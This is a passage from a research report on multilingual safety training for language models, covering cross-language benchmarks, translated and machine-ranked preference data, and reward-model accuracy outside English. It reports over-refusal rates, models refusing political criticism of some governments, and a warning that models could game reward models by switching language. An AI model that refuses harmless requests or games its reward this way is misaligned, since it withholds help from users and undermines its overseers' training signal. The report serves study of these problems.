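To test whether training on one kind of harm also reduces the other, Aakanksha and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on global harms, local harms or both. The table shows the share of each version's answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions they report.

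| Harms in the safety training | Fine-tuning only: local prompts | Fine-tuning only: global prompts | With DPO: local prompts | With DPO: global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 11.4% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

With DPO, training on global harms alone reduced harmful answers by 66.2% on global prompts and by 59.3% on local ones. Much of what the model learned about global harms therefore also helped with local ones. But the global examples were in all six languages, so this experiment doesn't show that English examples alone would protect Hindi speakers from local harms.

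After DPO, training on local harms alone gave the best result for both local and global harms. This advantage may be partly chance, because the three versions differed by less than two percentage points on either kind of prompt without DPO, and it is hard to see why adding global examples would make a model worse at handling global harms.

The human checks suggest that all of these rates are too low. Native speakers judged a sample of answers and found about twice as many harmful ones as GPT-4 did. For the model trained with DPO, they judged 30.5% of answers harmful, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4. The researchers describe agreement between GPT-4 and people as high, and for this model it was 79.7%. But if all three figures describe the same answers, GPT-4 missed about 60% of those that people judged harmful.

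People judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, and by their count, training still reduced harmful answers by 46%. The comparison pools global and local prompts, so it can't show whether GPT-4 had more trouble with the local ones. GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers for training, so it may have rewarded some of the answers that native speakers objected to.

### Indonesia and its regional languages

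*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,514 prompts for Indonesia. Five of its six areas of risk come from an English benchmark. The sixth is specific to Indonesia and covers ethnic stereotypes, disputed history, insults to local religions and the misuse of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy, to justify abuses. The researchers wrote 321 prompts for this area by hand, and a model expanded them to 1,042. They adapted the other prompts from English, for instance by replacing the name DeShawn with Slamet and social security numbers with the Indonesian equivalent.

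They also translated 500 of the prompts into colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table shows how often some of the ten models they tested gave unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4o. A dash means the researchers did not test the model in that language.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
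|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |
| Sailor2 8B after safety training | 7.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% | – |

Two models built for particular regions, SahabatAI for Indonesia and Sailor2 for Southeast Asia, gave more unsafe answers than the general-purpose models in the table. Building a model for a region therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be safe there.

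Sailor2 became much safer after supervised fine-tuning on the 2,014 prompts left out of the test set, paired with safe answers from GPT-4o. On Indonesia-specific prompts, its unsafe answers fell from 57 to 11 in formal Indonesian and from 60 to 15 in Javanese. All the training examples were in formal Indonesian, so feedback on local harms can evidently carry over between languages of the same country. The gain would probably be smaller on new requests, because many of the training and test prompts are variations on the same handwritten ones. The researchers did not test for over-refusal.

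### Breadth across languages

Benchmarks that cover many languages make it harder to separate the effect of language from the effect of content. *LinguaSafe*, by Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian and Malay. Some entries come from native sources, and others are English prompts translated or adapted to the local culture. The researchers consulted local laws for the material on crime. A language model produced the first translations, and revision by models and people then reduced the share with errors from 71% to 12% in a Bengali sample and from 36% to 3% in a Malay one.

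The benchmark's vulnerability score combines failures to recognise harmful content with unsafe answers, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 28.3 in Hungarian and 5.9 in Thai, though it also refused many harmless requests in Thai. English had the lowest score for only four of the nine models, although Ning and colleagues write that most models did much better in English. The native material differs between languages, so the Hungarian scores may be high because the Hungarian prompts were harder.

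In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics. They report that the safety results agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means agreement in all 12 languages at once, even a fairly consistent model could have a rate this low. A model that gave its usual result 84% of the time in each language, independently, would give the same result in all 12 on only about 12% of prompts.

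### Written rules for African countries

A developer can also write down local rules and have a separate guard model check conversations against them. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *UbuntuGuard*, using questions from a Google project involving 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

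For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules about how a chatbot should respond. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages, and filtering left 2,307 test cases in those languages. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

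| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Several models handled the English rules and conversations almost perfectly, even though these concern the same African settings. The drop therefore comes mainly from the change of language, including translation errors. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. Abdullahi and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that models lack cultural grounding.

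For 11 of the 15 models, keeping the rules in English worked better than translating them. A developer could do this today, but some of the people the rules protect would be unable to read them. The bigger weakness is that, although the experts supplied the questions, the rules for what a good answer in Ghana or Malawi should look like came from GPT-5, an American company's model.

### Knowing a norm and applying it

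Models often fail to apply local norms that they can identify when asked about them directly. Half of XL-SafetyBench tests this with 100 everyday tasks for each of ten countries. In one, a user wants help with a thank-you gift in France that involves chrysanthemums, which signify death there. The model should point out the problem while helping with the task. Ten leading models identified the sensitive detail 83.2% of the time on average when a short question centred on it, but only 49.9% of the time when the same kind of detail was a minor part of a longer task. Every model did worse on the longer tasks.

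In tests by Choi and colleagues, the average score was 69.5% for the United States but below 40% for India and Türkiye. They also tested 27 models made for particular countries, and most scored below 15%. As with SahabatAI, training on more text in a language did not by itself teach a model to act on local norms. These failures look more like missing feedback than missing knowledge, so examples from local speakers could help.

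### Whose judgement should decide

Anyone who collects local feedback has to decide what counts as harm. IndoSafety counts support for a region's separation from Indonesia as unsafe. The Hausa project described in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* removed copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse from the categories in its English source. Its researchers considered these four Western or not prominent in the local context. Some Hausa speakers might still consider privacy violations harmful, for example if their medical records had leaked.

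The best argument for a single worldwide policy is that following local norms can mean adopting local censorship. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models, in English and as a user in Australia, to write political criticism. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries such as Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. For example, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king.

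The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies may have weighed legal risks. In either case, the restriction affected a user whose own country does not impose it. Feedback in local languages could make this worse if the people giving it are afraid to approve of political criticism.

A single policy is also simpler to test, and the developer does not have to guess which country's norms apply to a user. The user's language is a poor guide to those norms, since Arabic speakers live under many legal systems and a Thai speaker may live in Australia.

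But a worldwide policy still reflects the norms of whoever writes it, and it may overlook people its writers have never heard of. Abdullahi and colleagues argue that regions should have "a measure of sovereignty in defining acceptable behavior". Local people are more likely to recognise a threat and will suffer most if a company misses it. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, which found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Companies also have to obey local law. Lemofouet and colleagues list a benchmark, ML-Bench, whose tests are based on regional regulations in 14 languages.

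The weakness of the argument for local norms is that people in the same region disagree about them. Meta's survey found wide differences in values within each of five countries. Governments can easily claim to speak for everyone, and minorities may need protection from the majority's norms. Under IndoSafety's rule, a model would refuse to help a Papuan write a peaceful case for independence.

A compromise is for every model to refuse to help with the same serious harms everywhere, while people in each country could add to the list but not shorten it. IndoSafety's categories have roughly this structure. So do those in the other half of XL-SafetyBench, which has 25 types of harm for all countries and another 25 for each country.

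Whether this keeps censorship out depends on what people can add. Some additions only help a model apply the core, such as the meaning of a slur or an explanation of how *jeonse* fraud works. The Aya results suggest that such additions could help a lot, because a model that has learned to refuse global harms already handles many local ones. Other additions create new prohibitions, such as a ban on insulting a king. These need a much stronger justification, and a developer could check them against international human rights standards before adopting them. A government may still present a new prohibition as an explanation, for example by describing a peaceful opposition party as an extremist group.

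Models can also tell people about a law without enforcing it. XL-SafetyBench includes laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch, and it gives credit for pointing out the risk. Someone in Bangkok who is about to post a joke about the king may want the warning, and a model can give it while still helping someone in Brisbane write the same joke.

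## Translated and machine-generated feedback

In the earlier example, paying people to judge answers in 23 languages cost about $310,500, and in many languages raters are hard to find at any price. Researchers therefore often use machines to produce some or all of the feedback. Most of these substitutes involve very little input from speakers of the language.

| Substitute | Where the two answers come from | Who decides which is better |
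|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs | Machine translation of two English answers | Whoever judged the English pair |
| Model-ranked answers | Models writing in the target language | Another model |
| Corrected translations | A machine translation and a person's correction of it | The person who corrected it |

### Translating English data

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early large-scale attempt in *Okapi*. They started with Alpaca, 52,000 English instructions generated by an OpenAI model, and generated 106,000 more the same way. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000 instructions and their answers into 26 languages, including Russian, Nepali and Kannada. An earlier project had translated only the instructions and asked ChatGPT to answer them in the target language. Lai and colleagues decided against this because they expected ChatGPT to invent more facts and write more toxic text in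 languages other than English.

The same reasoning makes translation attractive for safety training. A refusal translated into Nepali is still a refusal, and someone has already judged it better than the harmful answer. But translation introduces artefacts, which are errors and recurring phrasings that a native writer would not produce.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary translation into Hindi corrupts code, web addresses and formulas. The researchers had a large Llama model translate whole prompts and answers while leaving such parts unchanged. A second model scored the translations for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on all five. This filter, together with a check that each answer still fitted its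 prompt, cut 200,000 examples to 100,000. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 of the filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The researchers translated the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data, with Google's ordinary service instead.

Another check is to translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) filtered about 60,000 preference pairs this way for a Hindi model. Adding them to 200,000 English pairs improved the model's overall performance. Back-translation catches sentences that have lost their meaning, but it can miss stiff, literal Hindi, because such Hindi can translate back into good English.

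Stiff phrasing does less harm in a preference pair than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates it along with the refusal. Suppose training makes the model likelier to write translated-sounding prose, which raises the log-ratio of both answers in the DPO loss by the same amount *c*. The loss depends only on the difference, so *c* cancels:

$$\beta\big[(a_w + c) - (a_l + c)\big] = \beta\,(a_w - a_l)$$

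Here *a_w* and *a_l* are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. If only one answer is a translation, as in the pairs that Dang and colleagues used, *c* doesn't cancel. The model can then lower its loss by learning to recognise translations.

Changes in meaning are more dangerous. In the Bengali translation, the question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car. Refusing to answer was then wrong, and a preference pair that favors the refusal would teach the model to over-refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which prompts combining several kinds of harm changed meaning in translation. They also cite a moderation tool for Singapore that performed worse when its developers trained it on naively translated data.

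Translation also increases the number of examples but not the variety of requests. Okapi's 26 translations total about 4.1 million examples but contain only 158,000 different requests. These all derive from 205 instructions that people wrote in English, so none is a request that only a Nepali speaker would think to make.

### Letting a model rank the answers

To train its reward models, Okapi had each language model write four answers to a prompt in the target language. ChatGPT translated the prompt and the answers into English and ranked the answers for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Each ranking gives six preference pairs. Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on these rankings generally worked better than supervised fine-tuning alone, though low-resource languages remained harder. Because ChatGPT judged the naturalness of its own translations, a clumsy answer in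 Kannada could rank first if its translation read smoothly.

*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) used GPT-4 to rank answers without translating them first. Seven models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers presented in a different order each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five rankings. A judge would produce a similar figure if it had about a 54% chance of picking the first ranking's winner again in each of the other four.

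Devine measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*. If *R_i* is the sum of the ranks that answer *i* received in *m* rankings of *n* answers, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

*W* is 1 when two rankings of three answers are identical (rank sums of 2, 4 and 6) and 0 when they are opposite (three sums of 4). In five of the six languages tested, training on the half of the prompts with the highest *W* produced better chat scores than training on all of them. All six languages have plenty of data.

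The filter removes pairs on which GPT-4's judgments were inconsistent, but it can't remove pairs on which GPT-4 was consistently wrong. GPT-4 was also one of the seven models being compared, and it had the highest average score.

Training on answers written by a model can also make another model worse at refusing harmful requests. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment that trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rates rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the problem.

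### Corrections as preferences

Translators often correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, which produces two versions of a text and a human judgement that one is better. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) turns such corrections into training data. The prompt asks for a translation of an English sentence, the corrected version is the preferred answer, and the raw machine translation is the rejected one. In one German pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the translator replaced it with *Verräter*.

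The paper uses 100 pairs in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. Some pairs carry no information. In one of the two samples the paper prints, the translator changed nothing, so the preferred and rejected answers are identical and comparing them gives a zero gradient.

CAPO is also the name of a new loss, which drops DPO's reference model and adds a term meant to reflect how confident the model is in each pair:

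$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

As printed, the ratio shrinks when the model favours the preferred answer, because log-probabilities are negative, although Pokharel and colleagues write that it grows. If the corrected translation has a log-probability of −40 and the raw one −60, the ratio is 0.67, and if the two are swapped it is 1.5. With α at 2, as in the experiments, the extra term also lowers the loss for two equally likely answers from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model has learned anything, so CAPO's low training loss is not a sign of better learning.

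The measured gains are small. On a chat benchmark in seven languages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.03 out of 10 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. Its German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07.

None of these tests concerns safety, and the pairs teach a model how to translate. A safety project could ask speakers to correct machine-translated refusals, which would be quicker than writing new ones. The resulting pairs would teach the model to refuse in good Turkish, but not when to refuse, since both answers in each pair are refusals. To teach that, the project would still need pairs in which the rejected answer is harmful.

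### From one English prompt to hundreds

MSafeTemp is the largest attempt to make multilingual safety data by machine. Three researchers at ETH Zurich released it in October 2026 with *How I Aligned Your Model*. It is meant to add the local content that plain translation lacks.

One of its English prompts asks for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. Google's Gemma-4-31B replaces the words that carry the harm with labelled slots, which leaves a template about a target group, a harmful activity and a victim. It translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases of the template. It then fills the slots in the target language in three ways:

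- Generic fillings keep the request harmful without tying it to a place. In German, one has football fans harassing the opposing team's referee.
- Local fillings use real groups, events or institutions. The German one names a far-right movement and asks it to harass naturalised citizens.
- Harmless fillings keep the sentence but change what it asks for. One might invite neighbours to a surprise party for a teacher.

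Another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, judges the results. The harmless versions guard against the over-refusal that RefusEU's harmful-only pairs could encourage. They are also the hardest to make. The judge rejected only about 1% of the generic harmful prompts but nearly half of the harmless candidates for the training data.

The local material comes from a "cultural card" for each language, which Gemma also wrote. The researchers edited the cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. Each card has between 19 and 68 local names and terms, and only 28% of the templates could include one. Swahili has the shortest card, and five of its 19 entries make up 77% of the local material filled into the Swahili templates. A Swahili speaker might have chosen quite different entries.

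The paper gives the size of the corpus both as "more than 1 million" prompts and as 1.8 million. Both figures describe the part in 44 languages, which has 1,841,915 prompts (1,473,095 for training and 368,820 for testing). A separate test set in 60 languages adds 216,486 prompts, for a total of just over 2 million.

| Part | English originals | Languages | Generic harmful | Local harmful | Harmless or borderline |
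|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 2,500 | 44 | 1,537,628 | 97,120 | 207,167 |
| Test only | 200 | 60 | 173,743 | 9,463 | 33,280 |

The number of originals better reflects the variety of requests. Each of the 2,500 produced about 737 prompts on average, and all but ten are adversarial prompts such as elaborate role-plays, so the corpus poorly represents what people ask in any of the 44 languages. However, the researchers kept all versions of an original together in either the training or the test set, so no test prompt is a translation or paraphrase of a training prompt.

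### Testing released models on the new prompts

The researchers tested open models on the 60-language set, which was translated from 200 direct requests in HarmBench, an English benchmark. The first three numeric columns show how often the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Local | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
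| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Testing Olmo only in English would miss its safety failures in other languages. Its rate of unsafe responses was zero on the original English prompts, but on the translations it ranged from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. Qwen avoided such a gap without refusing everything. Its rate was no higher than 1.2% in any language, and it refused 17% of the harmless prompts in the other test set, which imitate adversarial prompts. GPT-OSS-20B was nearly as safe as Qwen but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

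Llama's result is in the opposite direction, like those of the Grok models in the Stanford study. Its English rate has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 18.0%, well above the 4.5% to 6.1% for translated prompts. Some of the difference comes from the wording of the originals, because Llama's rate was only 8.0% on English versions made from the templates. On the 500 held-out originals of the other set, its rates were 6.7% in English and 5.6% in translation, with overlapping intervals.

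Most models answered more safely with local fillings, but the comparison is slightly unfair because Gemma could also rephrase the request around a local name. In tests of two models with the wording held fixed, local and generic fillings led to unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures occurred with both. In the German example, Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions and complied with the local one. Local content probably explains only part of why the failures differ, because most templates that drew an unsafe answer did so with only some of their fillings, so two sets of generic fillings would also disagree to some extent.

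### Training on machine-made data

The researchers then fine-tuned several small open models on refusals of the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general instructions. Next, they trained each model with DPO on pairs of its own responses, which GPT-OSS-120B labelled. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus involved a harmful prompt, because by then the model rarely produced a harmful answer to use as the rejected one. DPO therefore mostly taught the model to stop refusing harmless requests.

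In the table, the first two measures are averages over languages on the HarmBench set, and the last is the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Stage | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | Fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | Then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
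| | Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | Then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | Then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

Unsafe answers fell by more than 85% in all three models. Two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the change for Llama and Apertus on a sample of responses.

Olmo's improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests, but only outside English. Its over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%. Averaging the share of harmful prompts handled safely and the share of harmless prompts answered gives a score that rose only from 88% to 89% for Olmo, so training mostly moved its threshold for refusing. The score rose from 90% to 96% for both Llama and Apertus, which learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better. Of the earlier explanations, Olmo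 seems to fit the one about a weak representation of harm outside English, while the other two seem to have mainly lacked feedback.

The harmless test prompts come from the same pipeline as the training data, so the results on them may look better than they should. On OR-Bench, an independent test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals may be correct, because the researchers' judge considered about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts harmful.

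The drop in mathematics may have little to do with the safety data. The researchers suspect the general instructions, which made up 73.5% of the training mix. A comparison using the base version of a newer model, Apertus-v1.5-8B, supports this. Its mathematics score fell from 67.6% to 66.8% when they trained it on the safety data alone, and to 58.0% when they added the general instructions.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the training data, including Basque, Georgian, Hausa and Zulu. After training, the unsafe-answer rate in these languages was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the languages used for training. This is strong evidence that refusals carry over between languages, but the training data covered 44 languages, not English alone. Many of the sixteen are also closely related to one of the 44, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Galician is to Spanish.

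### Fifteen sets of ratings

People who work in AI safety or content moderation checked a sample of the prompts in languages they speak well. They returned 15 sets of ratings covering 11 languages, 600 judgements in all. The prompts averaged 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit.

Raters endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong, were unsure about 12% and skipped 3%. Some thought that a softened or fictional version of a harmful request was still harmful. If they are right about the 19%, some of the refusals counted as over-refusal were correct, and training a model to answer those prompts would make it less safe. The disputed labels could account for most of Olmo's 19.8% over-refusal rate, but only if Olmo refused almost exactly those prompts.

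The averages also hide large differences between languages. English and German raters endorsed 79 of 80 labels each, while the Croatian rater endorsed 24 of 40. The one Greek rater gave a naturalness score of 3.38. Ten of the 11 languages checked are European and the other is Chinese, so nobody checked the Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali prompts, where machine-written text is more likely to be flawed.

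### What speakers prefer

The raters saw only prompts, and no speaker of any of the 44 languages compared two answers. Every version of a prompt inherits its harm label from the English original, although the researchers acknowledge that a local name can make a request more serious than that label suggests. The training data therefore reflects a few models' judgments about what makes a good refusal, applied to requests labeled harmful in English datasets.

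This matters most for how the model refuses and for borderline requests, such as a joke about a neighbouring people or a question about a banned political party. Machine-made pairs can't show whether Yoruba speakers find a refusal rude, whether they would prefer an explanation or a warning, or whether people in two regions would disagree. Having GPT-4 rank the answers more times doesn't help, because every ranking still comes from GPT-4.

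Developers could check how far to trust such data in a given language by asking a few speakers to judge a sample. If three speakers each judged the same 100 machine-made pairs, at the pay and speed assumed earlier, wages would be $450 per language, or $19,800 for all 44. If most of them agreed with the machine on 80 of the 100 pairs, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 72% and 88%. That estimate is precise enough for a developer to judge whether the machine's choices are usable in Yoruba, for example, and the developer could use the 20 disputed pairs to decide where to spend money on human feedback.

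## Reward models and automated judges outside English

A few speakers can check a sample of machine-made answer pairs, but a reward model or an automated judge has to score the rest. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model scores Amharic answers wrongly, the trained model will learn the wrong behaviour in Amharic, however good the prompts are. DPO needs no reward model, but an automated judge often picks the better answer in each pair, and its mistakes become training data.

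Researchers usually measure a reward model or automated judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it ranks the better answer first (random guessing gives 50%).

### What a weak scorer teaches

Suppose a developer has 3,000 harmful prompts in English and 3,000 in another language, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The reward model ranks 90% of the English pairs correctly, but only 60% of the pairs in the other language.

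| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that favour the refusal | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Pairs that favour the harmful answer | 300 | 1,200 |
| Share pointing the wrong way | 10% | 40% |

If the errors are random, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference for refusing matches the share of pairs that favour a refusal. With accuracy *a*, training multiplies the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer by

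$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, the factor is 81 in English and 2.25 in the other language. A model that refused 5% of the time before training would then refuse 81% of the time in English but only 11% in the other language. Labelling more pairs with the same reward model wouldn't help, because it wouldn't move the minimum of the loss.

In practice, a reward model's errors are rarely random. For example, it might rank every pair of answers correctly except those about fraud, where it always prefers the harmful one. Training with it would then teach the language model to help with fraud, and no one could tell from the reward model's overall accuracy.

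### Borrowing a reward model from another language

A developer with no feedback in a language can try a reward model trained on feedback in another language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards* on summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and on chatbot answers in English, Spanish and Russian. They used each reward model for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several sampled answers. In the best case, people preferred the results to the original model's answers in more than 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

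A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns quirks of its training language, such as scoring certain words higher. A model writing in that language can exploit these quirks, while a model writing in another language rarely produces those words. Their evidence is thin, because a model based only on word counts explained nearly the same share of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language (65%) as when it judged another (63%). Better data is another possible reason. English was most often the best source language, perhaps because it had more and better annotators.

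Even weak reward models helped. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate as always guessing the more common label, yet it improved models in other languages. A reward model that is right somewhat more often than wrong still moves training in the right direction on average, though slowly. But these experiments used small, older models and fairly well-resourced languages, and neither task involved refusals.

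Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) did include safety in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They combined 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets, two of them about safety, and machine-translated them into four languages. They then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on either the English originals or one of the translations. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of a translated test.

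| Test language | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Korean | 80.9% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

Training on English pairs beat training on machine translations of the same pairs in all eight comparisons, though some of the margins are tiny. The comparisons didn't test whether English pairs would also beat judgements by Korean speakers.

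On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained reward models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones. The average obscures this because the English-trained models were much more accurate on reasoning. Hong and colleagues also used the English-trained reward model to label answers for DPO, which improved a larger Qwen model's win rate by up to 9.3 points on an instruction-following test that did not measure refusals.

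### Accuracy in 23 languages

The widest comparison of reward models is *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). It uses Google Translate to put about 2,870 English preference pairs, 736 of them about safety, into 23 languages, and it tests three kinds of scorer. Classifiers are the usual kind of reward model, generative scorers are language models prompted to compare two answers, and implicit scorers are DPO-trained models whose probabilities supply the reward.

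| Scorer | Kind | Best language | Worst language | Change in safety accuracy from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% | −3.2 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Generative | Italian, 73.3% | Korean, 68.6% | +2.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% | −3.4 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% | −11.7 |
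| Tülu 2 13B | Implicit | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% | −11.5 |

The best and worst languages are those with the highest and lowest accuracy over all categories. Generative scorers lost about 3% on average outside English, and the other two kinds lost more than 8%. Tülu's accuracy in Persian is close to that of the weak scorer in the example above.

A scorer's results on helpfulness do not reliably predict its results on safety. The URM model lost 20.8 points on chat but only 3.4 on safety, while the BTRM model lost slightly more on safety than on chat. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly ranked 96% of ordinary chat pairs in Arabic but 87% of safety pairs. The paper also introduces judges trained for multilingual evaluation. On Arabic safety pairs, the smallest of these scored 76%, compared with 69% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, but the 14-billion-parameter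 judge and the Qwen model of that size both scored 82%.

M-RewardBench doesn't include Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba, and its translated test pairs may not resemble what people write. *MM-Eval*, another test of judges and reward models, relies more on text from native speakers. *mR3* (2025) reports main tests, including a safety set, in 18 languages and a further test set in 122.

Lai and colleagues built Okapi's rankings by translating answers into English before scoring them. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that this workaround gave unreliable scores, even for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

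### Scores that shift with the language

A reward model can rank pairs of answers well in two languages and still give higher scores to answers in one of them. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight scorers the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get high scores, while English, French and Italian got low ones. For the prompted judges, the gap between languages was about half a point on a five-point scale.

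Pairwise accuracy can't reveal such a shift, because the scores of both answers in a pair move together. But the shift badly affects a filter that uses one threshold for all languages. One reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly. With the same threshold, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter removed it only in English.

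The effect on RLHF depends on which languages the model can answer in. If every answer to a prompt is in Ukrainian, each gets the same bonus *c*, and dividing by *Z(x)* cancels it. If the model can choose between two languages, the bonus multiplies the odds of the favoured language by *e*^(c/β), or about 2.7 when *c* and β are both 0.5. Zhou and colleagues warn that models could learn to switch languages to get more reward, but they did not train any models to test this.

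Scores tended to be higher in languages whose text the underlying model predicted less well. Predictability can't fully explain the differences, because language still affected scores after accounting for it, and within a single language, less predictable chat answers mostly scored lower. Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the gaps in acceptance by 61% on average. The remaining gaps were partly due to the shift varying between answers, which a fixed correction can't remove.

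### Safety classifiers

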